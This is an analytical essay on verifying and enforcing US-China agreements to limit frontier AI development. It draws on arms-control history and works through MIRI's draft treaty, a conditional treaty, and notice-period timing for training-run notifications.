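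*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a pause between a leading country and a follower in which this window shrinks. The pause can hold only while both countries gain enough from it to make deterring a secret breakout worthwhile. In one example, they no longer do after 18.9 months. That figure depends on the numbers Gan chose, so it isn't a forecast, but the example shows why monitoring that works at first may later be inadequate.

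### Restricting research

Governments could try to slow the improvement in algorithms by restricting research as well as chips. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) examines how they might check compliance. Checking is hard because many experiments are small. Scher cites a study of the methods behind two leading models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, which found that researchers had developed about half of the innovations with fewer than eight H100-equivalents. He knows of no method that could reliably find every cluster that small in the world.

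The task is less difficult because many ideas that work in small experiments fail in larger ones, so researchers eventually need more compute, which is easier to detect. It also helps that perhaps only tens of thousands of people have the skills to advance the best models. Scher guesses that criminal penalties would reduce effort on such research to between 1 and 10 per cent of its earlier level, though he calls this speculative.

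He lists 28 mechanisms in four groups. A few of them help to prevent violations and do not detect them.

| Purpose | Number | Examples | Main weakness |
|---|---:|---|---|
| Finding secret projects | 8 | Whistleblowers, intelligence, interviews, international search warrants | Small projects leave few traces |
| Monitoring declared organisations | 12 | Automated code review, resident auditors, research plans filed in advance | Inspectors must confirm that they see all the relevant work |
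| Checking declared chips | 5 | Review of training code, monitoring of what models are asked to do | They reveal nothing about hidden chips |
| Stopping dangerous models and methods from spreading | 3 | Better security at AI companies | They may only delay a secret project |

Scher thinks whistleblower programmes, interviews and ordinary intelligence work are easy to start, and expects whistleblowers and intelligence to be the most effective ways to find secret projects. One model is the US Securities and Exchange Commission's programme, which gives whistleblowers 10 to 30 per cent of the penalties collected and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. Signed statements from several employees would also be easy to introduce, but a skilled violator could arrange false ones.

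He prefers automated checks for declared organisations. An AI system could read a company's code and report to inspectors only whether it contained forbidden research. A similar review of large training runs could discourage secret research elsewhere. A hidden group might discover a better method on a few chips, but it would want a large cluster to make full use of the method, and reviewers could notice something unfamiliar there. Most checks on how chips are used still need substantial research.

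Scher warns that governments could use some of the 28 mechanisms to suppress legitimate research or political opponents, which may make those mechanisms undesirable. He doesn't sort them all by this risk, though he thinks whistleblower programmes pose little of it. Software that records everything researchers do at work, official review of papers before publication, and secured workplaces that ban personal devices all seem much more dangerous. Lie detectors could also harm innocent people, because scientists have not established that they are reliable for screening.

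The hardest problem for Scher is again the secret data centre. A hidden project currently needs chips and skilled researchers, who may reveal it, but it will need only the chips if AI systems learn to do the research themselves.

### Three arguments against a treaty

Some American analysts oppose any binding agreement with China on AI. Their objections combine claims about what monitors could find out with claims about what governments want and would be prepared to do.

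In *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China*, an article for the Council on Foreign Relations, Chris McGuire argues that China cares more about closing an eight-month gap with the United States than about keeping dangerous models from terrorists. He also thinks China uses safety talks to seek American technology and has a poor record of keeping arms control commitments. Besides doubting China's intentions, he says any agreement would be "impossible to verify". He concludes that no effective agreement is possible while China believes it can catch up and does not fear punishment for cheating.

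In *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would Be a Disastrous Mistake*, published by the National Institute for Public Policy, Dodge and Hochberg (2026) say that China would sign an agreement in order to cheat, while American courts would make American companies obey it. Besides doubting China's intentions, they argue that inspectors cannot count AI as they would weapons, because it is a general-purpose technology and one model can draft both a legal brief and a fraudulent email. They also think that companies' need to protect their models makes effective verification impossible. They want Washington to deny China chips and chipmaking tools instead.

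The R Street Institute's *AI Dialogue with China* favours talks but not binding limits. It identifies two ways a treaty can fail. A party may leave openly and build what it likes, as Japan did after renouncing the Washington Naval Treaty in 1934, or it may stay and cheat in secret, as the Soviet Union did with biological weapons. Whether a state does either depends on its intentions. The paper separately argues that AI has no equivalent of naval tonnage, and that outsiders cannot tell a compliant research programme from one that breaks the rules.

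### What the verification research can answer

The claim that there is nothing to count is too broad. Dodge and Hochberg describe the competition partly in terms of hours of chip use and electricity, both of which are measurable. Their preferred policy also depends on tracking chips. If the United States cannot tell where its chips go, it will struggle both to deny them to China and to verify a treaty. They admit that current export controls have many gaps. Their argument is stronger for harmful uses of a model, which random checks can easily miss.

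The R Street Institute objects that a model's number of parameters, the adjustable values inside it, is a poor measure of its capability. Most proposals would count compute instead. Compute is an imperfect measure too, as tonnage was of a battleship's strength. The more serious difference is how quickly developers get more capability from the same compute. No navy could get three times the fighting power from the same tonnage every year. R Street is largely right about small experiments but wrong to extend its objection to training runs that need tens of thousands of chips.

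McGuire does not explain why verification would be impossible. He also expects that China would comply with a later agreement if the United States had a much larger lead, because China would fear that superior American AI would detect cheating. That implies violations can leave evidence. Harack and colleagues estimate that states will need about five years before they can check what data centres compute, which supports the narrower claim that states cannot yet verify detailed rules. They could, however, start counting declared chips now.

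Monitors also do not need to catch every violation. *There is no need for mutually trusted chips* argues that a state in an agreement would want to keep its cheating secret, so a high enough chance of exposure can deter it. R Street's Soviet example shows the danger of a treaty without inspectors, and its Japanese example involves no secret.

Better evidence cannot answer the claims about political will. If Beijing thinks it can overtake the United States, accurate chip counts will not make it want to stop. The claim that China would certainly cheat is harder to defend. Dodge and Hochberg rely heavily on China's conduct in trade, where the penalties have often been small, and on violations by Germany and the Soviet Union. They acknowledge that other governments knew Germany was violating the Treaty of Versailles but lacked the will to act, so better monitoring would not have fixed that.

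McGuire proposes changing China's incentives by tightening export controls until the American lead reaches 18 to 24 months, at which point China might want limits on American AI. But Epoch AI notes that earlier restrictions increased the incentive to smuggle, and more smuggling would make a later Chinese declaration harder to check. Fearon's model also suggests that a state has more reason to act early if it expects its rival to pull ahead quickly.

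### Chinese doubts about the United States

China has reasons to distrust an agreement. According to McGuire, leading Chinese military strategists describe arms control as a "struggle" in which great powers protect their advantages, and believe that concessions to Washington contributed to the Soviet Union's decline. McGuire is a critic of Beijing, but the view he reports is understandable in a country that is behind. Following his advice would strengthen that view, because he wants Washington to widen its lead first and negotiate when China has little leverage. Dodge and Hochberg openly call for the United States to keep "technical overmatch and escalation dominance".

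At the talks in Geneva in 2024, Chinese officials complained about export controls. McGuire took this as a sign that they were not serious about safety. Beijing may have thought it reasonable to ask why it should discuss shared risks with a government that was restricting its access to chips. Washington has also changed those restrictions abruptly. In April 2025 it required licences for the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed to meet earlier export rules, and in July it relaxed the requirement. A promise of chips in return for Chinese restraint would therefore need some protection against another reversal.

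American courts can make companies obey a treaty, but they did not stop George W. Bush from leaving the ABM Treaty or Donald Trump from leaving the Iran deal. Both withdrawals were public, so inspecting data centres could not remove China's fear that the United States will choose to leave another agreement.

Other Chinese concerns are about evidence. In July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over alleged back doors in its H20 chip, and the company denied having built any. Beijing would be just as suspicious of American chips that reported their own location or activity. It would also need to inspect American military and intelligence sites, or find some other way to account for the chips there.

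Equal inspection standards might still favour the United States, which has far more computing power. Suppose monitors cannot account for 1 per cent of each country's chips. If China has the equivalent of two million H100s, 20,000 would be unaccounted for, slightly too few to complete a run of 10^26 FLOP in 116 days. If the United States has ten million, 100,000 would be unaccounted for, enough for four such runs in the same period. China could reasonably ask for a limit on the number of unexplained chips instead of the percentage, but American sites would then have to meet a standard five times as strict.

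## Duration, withdrawal and the answer to a violation

Inspectors cannot keep a government in an agreement that it wants to leave. If negotiators cannot get a believable permanent commitment, they can instead agree on how long a commitment lasts, how a party may leave it, and what happens if a party breaks it. These terms largely determine how much warning the other side gets.

### Fixed terms and reviews

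A fixed term lets a government accept a limit it would not accept permanently, and sets a date for both sides to renegotiate. But a rival can wait for the limit to end, and relations may be too bad to renew it when that date arrives.

The NPT began with a term of 25 years. The American and Soviet drafts had proposed unlimited duration, but Italy, West Germany and others did not want to give up nuclear weapons permanently under an untried treaty. Article X therefore required members to meet after 25 years and decide by majority whether to extend the treaty indefinitely or for one or more fixed periods. In May 1995 they extended it indefinitely without a vote. As part of the bargain, members agreed to strengthen their five-yearly reviews and to finish negotiating a test ban by 1996. They finished negotiating the ban, but it has never taken effect. The Non-Proliferation and Disarmament Initiative's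 *Recommendations for consideration by the 2026 Review Conference of the Parties* (2026), a paper by twelve states without nuclear weapons, counts nine countries that must still ratify the ban before it can take effect.

Non-nuclear members gave up the chance to make each renewal depend on progress towards disarmament when they agreed to the extension, but they also protected the treaty from their own disputes. The review conferences of 2015, 2022 and 2026 ended without an agreed final document, and the treaty stayed in force each time. A review clause requires governments to discuss a treaty at set intervals, but usually nothing happens if they disagree.

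New START had no such protection. Its ten-year term was due to expire on 5 February 2021, and the United States and Russia agreed on the single permitted extension only two days earlier, after Joe Biden took office. Prolonging the treaty again would have required an amendment or a new treaty, either of which would have needed approval by two-thirds of the US Senate. By the time the extension ended, Russia had suspended its participation and was at war with Ukraine. In September 2025 Putin offered to observe the main limits for another year if the United States did the same, but his offer did not include inspections, and no binding agreement followed. The Non-Proliferation and Disarmament Initiative warned in March 2026 that the treaty's expiry had left the nuclear-weapon states without any binding, verifiable agreement on the size of their arsenals.

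The limits in the 2015 Iran deal were due to end in stages. Iran could operate only about 5,000 centrifuges for the first ten years. For fifteen years, it could not enrich uranium above 3.67 per cent or keep more than 300 kilograms of it. Inspectors would watch its centrifuge production for 20 years and its uranium ore for 25, so other governments would still have some warning after the limits ended. But the warning might have been very short. President Obama said in April 2015 that Iran's breakout time could shrink almost to zero in the last years of the limits. Supporters of the deal replied that it was already only two or three months.

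### Leaving on notice

Under most withdrawal clauses, a party decides for itself whether its supreme interests are at risk. Fewer governments would sign without such a clause, and a government that badly wanted to leave would probably stop complying anyway. The notice period gives the other parties time to persuade the withdrawing party to stay or to prepare for its exit.

The ABM Treaty required six months' notice of withdrawal. George W. Bush gave it on 13 December 2001, although Perkovich points out in *No Losers* that Russia was complying with the treaty. Putin called the decision a mistake but said it did not threaten Russia's security. The day after the treaty ended, Russia declared itself no longer bound by START II, which would have banned land-based missiles with several warheads. In 2018 Putin presented new weapons meant to get past missile defences and blamed the American withdrawal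 for them. The notice period had given Russia time to protest but not to respond militarily, which took many years. Russia could accept the delay because American missile defences also took years to build and still could not stop a large Russian attack.

North Korea showed how a state can evade a notice period. It announced its withdrawal from the NPT in March 1993 and suspended the decision one day before the three months' notice expired. In January 2003 it ended the suspension and claimed that it needed to wait only one more day. It tested a nuclear weapon in October 2006. Other members have never agreed on whether its withdrawal was valid.

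The Non-Proliferation and Disarmament Initiative has proposed ways to make withdrawing from the Non-Proliferation Treaty less useful. A state that withdrew would remain responsible for earlier violations, and its nuclear material and plants would stay under inspection. Countries that export nuclear equipment would reserve the right to demand it back. A government could still refuse to comply, but it could no longer claim that withdrawal had freed it to use civilian imports for a bomb.

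### Matching steps and automatic penalties

A state can also answer a breach by suspending a similar duty of its own. After Russia suspended New START in February 2023, the United States stopped sending Russia its twice-yearly figures on its nuclear forces. In June it stopped most notifications and revoked the visas of Russian inspectors. It promised to reverse these steps if Russia resumed compliance. Russia did not, so both countries ended up with less information about each other's forces.

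Iran tried something similar after the United States left the nuclear deal in May 2018. It kept to the limits for a year, then exceeded them in five steps about two months apart. It said it would reverse each step if it received the promised economic benefits, but European governments could not deliver them because their companies feared American sanctions. Matching steps work only if the other side wants to restore the old arrangement and is able to do so.

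The Iran deal also contained an automatic penalty, known as snapback. The UN Security Council had lifted its sanctions on Iran under Resolution 2231. If a participant complained of a serious breach, the sanctions would return after 30 days unless the Council voted to keep them lifted. Any permanent member could veto that vote, so Russia and China had no way to block the penalty.

The United States tried to use snapback in August 2020, but thirteen of the Council's fifteen members objected, mostly because the United States had already left the deal. Britain, France and Germany used snapback on 28 August 2025, seven weeks before it expired. They offered to delay the return of sanctions for up to six months if Iran readmitted inspectors, accounted for its enriched uranium and resumed talks with Washington. Iran did not satisfy them. A resolution to keep the sanctions lifted received only four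 votes, and the sanctions returned a month after the three countries had triggered snapback.

Russia and China called the move invalid and refused to enforce the sanctions. The sanctions also failed to restore inspections, since the draft peace plan of late 2026 still had to include a request that Iran admit inspectors to its bombed nuclear sites. Snapback can overcome a veto, but it cannot make governments stop trading with the violator. Its expiry date also gave the Europeans a reason to use it in 2025, even if they might have preferred more time for talks.

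### "After detection, what?"

In January 1961 the American strategist Fred Iklé published "After Detection—What?", in which he argued that governments were preoccupied with detecting violations and had neglected what they would do next. Roberts (2001), in *Revisiting Fred Iklé's 1961 Question, "After Detection—What?"*, quotes his warning that even very good inspections will not deter a state if "it can discourage, circumvent, or absorb our reaction".

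Iklé (1960), in *The Violation of Arms-Control Agreements*, divided the possible consequences of a violation into four kinds: the reaction of world opinion, the injured country's political response, military measures that restore the earlier balance, and measures that go further. He expected little from world opinion because people soon forget. He thought political and economic sanctions would be hard to sustain because the injured country might care more about other policies. Roberts explains that Iklé also doubted such sanctions would work without military measures to support them.

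Iklé thought that restoring the balance after a violation was a weak deterrent. A violator gains an advantage if it escapes detection and ends up no worse off if it is caught, which Iklé summarised as "heads you lose, tails we're even". In the detection condition, this means that L, the violator's net loss if the other side catches it in time, is zero, so cheating has a positive expected value unless detection is certain. Iklé wanted democracies to be ready to spend more on defence and risk a faster arms race than if they had never signed the agreement.

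Doubts about political will weaken deterrence even when the penalty is severe. Suppose G and L are both 10, so that deterring a violation requires more than a 50 per cent chance of punishment. If monitors have a 90 per cent chance of finding the violation in time, but the violator expects its rival to respond only half the time, the chance of punishment is 45 per cent. Perfect detection would raise it only to 50 per cent.

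Germany after 1919 is the best evidence for Iklé's argument. Its parliament had accepted the treaty under threat of invasion and blockade (German History in Documents and Images, *The Versailles Treaty Military Clauses*, 1919), so the Allies had good reason to expect resistance. Article 205 let inspectors go anywhere in Germany as often as they wished (Office of the Historian, *Inter-Allied Commissions of Control*). UNIDIR's *From Versailles to Baghdad* (2023) lists inaccurate data and a lack of German cooperation among the inspectors' problems, but they still found a good deal. The Auckland Star's *Arms in Germany* (1925) reported that in June 1925 the inspectors accused Germany of obstructing them, secretly keeping surplus weapons and giving young people military training.

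At first the Allies responded to Germany's failure to meet its disarmament obligations by staying in the area around Cologne for a year after they had been due to leave in January 1925. Then the political mood changed. In December 1926 the Manchester Guardian exposed secret military cooperation between Germany and the Soviet Union, where Allied inspectors had no access, and that same month the Allies agreed to withdraw the inspectors from Germany.

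Marshal Foch then announced that Germany had fully complied. Time's *Momentous Transition* said this was untrue and that Foch knew it, but thought Germany had disarmed enough to make France safe. According to Papers Past's *Germany's Obligations*, the Allies kept the inspectors' report on hidden weapons secret from 1927 until a Belgian senator had it published.

Time's judgement was reasonable in 1927, when Germany could not have defeated France. The Allies erred by giving up inspections without agreeing on what they would do if German forces grew. Hitler announced conscription and an air force in March 1935. Three months later, Britain signed an agreement that let Germany build a fleet up to 35 per cent the size of Britain's, much larger than Versailles allowed.

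The dispute over the INF Treaty gives Iklé more qualified support. The treaty banned American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. Its inspections ended in 2001, as its text provided, but the ban had no end date. According to American officials, Russia began testing a banned cruise missile in about 2008. The United States publicly accused Russia of a violation in 2014, and Russia began deploying the missile a few years later. Russia denied the charge and complained that American launchers in Romania could fire banned missiles.

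The delay was partly a problem of evidence. The United States did not publicly name the missile until 2017, and NATO's members did not jointly declare Russia in violation until December 2018. Roberts had noted in 2001 that allies often distrusted American evidence, and that disputing it could also suit them better than acting on it. The Trump administration gave six months' notice of withdrawal in February 2019, and the treaty ended that August. The United States could then build similar missiles, which was the restorative response that Iklé considered weak. Perkovich suggests that Russia may have cheated because it thought the military balance had moved against it since 1987. If so, renegotiating the treaty might have done more than penalizing Russia.

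### The Krasnoyarsk radar

In at least one major case, detecting a violation led to its correction. In 1983 American satellites found a huge radar under construction near Krasnoyarsk, deep inside Siberia. The ABM Treaty allowed new early-warning radars only on the edge of a country's territory and facing outwards, because a radar in the interior could help guide missile defences. The Soviet Union claimed this one was for tracking objects in space.

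The Reagan administration protested but stayed in the treaty, and American critics thought it was doing too little. The Heritage Foundation's *The Verification Issue* cited the radar as proof that detecting a violation does not bring a swift response. In a 1983 article held by the Reagan Library, Senator Malcolm Wallop had already complained that democracies come to value the arms control process above its results.

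The response was slow, but it worked. In September 1987 the Soviet Union let members of Congress visit the site, and it stopped construction the following month. In 1988 Washington said it would conclude no new strategic arms treaty until the Soviet Union had dismantled the radar. In 1989 the Soviet foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, agreed to dismantle it and publicly admitted that the radar had violated the treaty. The National Institute for Public Policy (2021) dates the affair from 1983 to 1993.

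The United States could withhold something Gorbachev wanted without starting a war or giving up the ABM Treaty. It also had plenty of time, because the radar never became operational. If the Soviet Union had finished the radar within a few months, the same policy would have been much too slow.

### MIRI's draft agreement

MIRI's draft treaty of November 2025, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, has much faster procedures and harsher penalties. It would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP and require approval and monitoring for runs between 10^22 and 10^24. The ban is strict, since training the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about four times the permitted compute. States could keep using existing models. An owner could keep up to 16 H100 chips together outside monitored facilities, and these would need about five years to reach 10^24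 FLOP at 40 per cent of full speed.

The United States and China would form an executive council, which other countries could later join. The council would decide by consensus. A technical body would run the monitoring, and either council member could veto its decisions. In an emergency, the head of the technical body could change the thresholds at once, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless the council approved it. This partly solves the problem of thresholds becoming outdated between reviews.

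A country accused of a violation would have to acknowledge the complaint within 36 hours and explain itself within five days, compared with ten under the Chemical Weapons Convention. If the explanation did not settle the matter, the council could order an inspection, and the host would have to let inspectors in within 24 hours. The council could then demand closer monitoring, require the violator to give up chips, or call for sanctions.

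The draft also permits "protective actions", including cyber sabotage, the seizure of chips and military strikes on data centres. A state could take them against members or non-members if it had credible evidence that the target was trying to build superintelligence. It would normally have to try other measures first, explain its aims publicly and stop once the danger had passed. Under the draft, other members should not retaliate against a proper protective action.

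The agreement would last indefinitely, and a state could leave on twelve months' notice. But the departing state would have to remove or disable its large chip clusters and advanced chipmaking equipment during those months. It could still face protective actions afterwards, so leaving would not free it from the ban. MIRI acknowledges that these conditions go beyond the withdrawal clauses it could readily find in earlier treaties. It also mentions stronger options, such as switches that would let the United States and China permanently shut down each other's clusters.

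### Who decides, and the risk of war

The draft's weakest point is that the two countries it most needs to restrain, China and the United States, could each block inspections on their own territory, because an inspection requires the council's consensus. Each could also prevent the council from finding it in violation. MIRI partly addresses this by giving both countries all the monitoring data and letting them conduct their own investigations, but their only strong remedy would then be to act alone.

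A state could take a protective action based on its own assessment of the evidence. The council would review the action afterwards, and the attacker could veto any criticism. Smaller countries could join debates if the council invited them, but the United States and China could amend the agreement without their consent. Countries that never signed could also be attacked under rules they had not accepted, and many lawyers would reject the claim that training a model justifies force in self-defence.

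False alarms make unilateral force more dangerous. In the earlier example of a monitoring system with plausible error rates, only about 15 per cent of alarms were correct. A state that believed superintelligence was weeks away might strike without waiting for a second check. The target state might see a strike on a data centre as the start of a wider war, especially if its armed forces used the building. A promise not to retaliate would be hard to believe, because a government would have to keep it just after an enemy had bombed its territory.

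The precedents MIRI cites are not very reassuring either. They are the cyberattack on Iran's centrifuges, the bombing of Iraq in 1998 and the strikes on Iran in June 2025. Neither country had nuclear weapons to retaliate with. Force may also delay a programme while making it harder to know what remains of it. Inspectors left Iraq just before the bombing and did not return for four years, and Iran suspended cooperation with the IAEA after the 2025 strikes.

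MIRI replies that states will use force if they feel sufficiently threatened, regardless of any treaty, and that written rules may deter violations and limit abuse. This is a fair argument for rules on evidence and proportionality, but a weaker one for approving attacks in advance, since a government could cite the agreement to excuse a strike it wanted for other reasons.

### A treaty with a condition

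Other proposals would stop AI development only when tests show a serious danger. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* mentions a 2025 proposal by Rebecca Scholefield and colleagues for a "conditional AI safety treaty". Developers who exceeded a compute threshold would have to submit to audits of their models, security and management. A network of national AI safety institutes would oversee the audits and could order a pause if the risks were unacceptable.

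Exceeding a compute threshold is itself a violation under MIRI's draft, whereas under the conditional treaty it triggers an examination. Suppose ten companies each plan a run of 10^26 FLOP, and one of the resulting models would be uncontrollable. MIRI's draft would stop all ten runs, while the conditional treaty would allow the nine harmless ones if the auditors could identify the tenth. If the tests had an 80 per cent chance of recognising the dangerous model, it would have a 20 per cent chance of passing.

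States should find the conditional treaty easier to accept, because they would give up less unless they saw evidence of danger. But "unacceptable" risk is harder to verify than the number of operations used in training. American and Chinese institutes might disagree about the same test results, and each would know which country's companies a pause would hurt most. Some tests can also be run only after training has produced a capable model. MIRI wants to stop training earlier because once a dangerous model exists, governments have to control its use as well as its training.

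### A two-year duty to notify

MIRI suggests reaching its full agreement in stages. In one early stage, the United States and China would notify each other of major training runs. Suppose they try this for two years. Both remain free to train, but each promises to report any run above 10^26 FLOP before it begins, declare the site, and allow basic checks of chips and electricity use.

The notice period should depend on how quickly a training run could change the balance between two countries. Suppose that country B withdraws and that a decisive run takes 60 days, which would require about 48,000 H100s at 40 per cent of full speed. Its rival, country A, needs 120 days to answer, for example by protecting its networks and completing a run of its own. A may also need 60 days to decide that B's withdrawal is serious, since governments sometimes give notice as a bargaining tactic.

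The table counts from the day B gives notice of withdrawal and shows the earliest run that B could lawfully begin without announcing it.

| Terms of withdrawal | B starts | B finishes | A is ready if it acts at once | A is ready if it first takes 60 days to decide |
|---|---:|---:|---|---|
| 90 days' notice, but duties end immediately | Day 0 | Day 60 | Day 120, 60 days late | Day 180, 120 days late |
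| 90 days' notice, with duties and monitoring in force | Day 90 | Day 150 | Day 120, 30 days early | Day 180, 30 days late |
| 180 days' notice, with duties and monitoring in force | Day 180 | Day 240 | Day 120, 120 days early | Day 180, 60 days early |

Ninety days' notice is useless if B can start its run on the first day. Keeping the duties in force for the whole period helps, but A would then have to begin its response within 30 days. With 180 days' notice, A could take two months to decide and still be ready on the day B became free to start an unannounced run. This would remain true even if better algorithms shortened the decisive run to almost nothing.

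The same reasoning applies to the notice B must give for each run. If B announced a run 90 days ahead, the run would finish on day 150, and a slow A would again be 30 days late. The agreement should therefore require at least 120 days' notice. Developers would dislike revealing their plans so early, but they usually have to arrange the chips and power for such large runs well in advance.

The threshold would also need regular review. If algorithms kept improving threefold a year, a threshold of 10^26 FLOP would have to fall to about 5.8 × 10^25 after six months. The two governments could agree on a schedule of reductions at the start and change it only by mutual consent. If they had to negotiate each reduction, either could keep the threshold high by refusing to agree.

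The parties should also decide on renewal by the end of the eighteenth month. If they decided against renewal, the remaining six months would give the same warning as a withdrawal. A treaty that took effect in January 2027 would expire just as a new American president took office in January 2029, so the parties should choose a different starting date or agree on a short automatic extension.

The responses to a breach could become more severe in stages:

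| Finding | Response | How B can end it |
|---|---|---|
| A late or incomplete notice | B acknowledges A's question within 36 hours and explains within five days | Give a convincing explanation |
| No convincing explanation | Inspectors visit within ten days and compare chip and electricity records | Let them settle the question |
| A refused visit or a confirmed unreported run | A withholds similar notices, and agreed trade benefits lapse after 30 days unless both sides vote to keep them | Report the run and admit inspectors |
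| A second unreported run, or one ten times the threshold | A may leave on ten days' notice | Negotiate a new agreement |

Withdrawing trade benefits would make the penalty more than restorative. If the United States had eased its restrictions on chip exports as part of the bargain, and China its restrictions on rare earth exports, each could withhold those exports after a violation. As with snapback, the violator could not veto the penalty. Only findings that both sides could check, such as a refused visit or a missing group of chips, should trigger it. Otherwise either government could invent a complaint when it wanted to stop trading.

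The agreement should not authorise military action over a missing notice, because a reporting failure does not show that a model is dangerous. Both countries would keep whatever right of self-defence they already had.

B could still start a 60-day run without notice. If monitors detected it on day 10 and A took 120 days to respond, A would be ready on day 130, 70 days after B finished. No withdrawal clause can prevent that. A would have to decide on and prepare its response in advance, so that it could be ready within 50 days of detection. If A could not do that, and a single 60-day run could be decisive, A would need a limit on B's ability to carry out such a run as well as B's promise to announce it.
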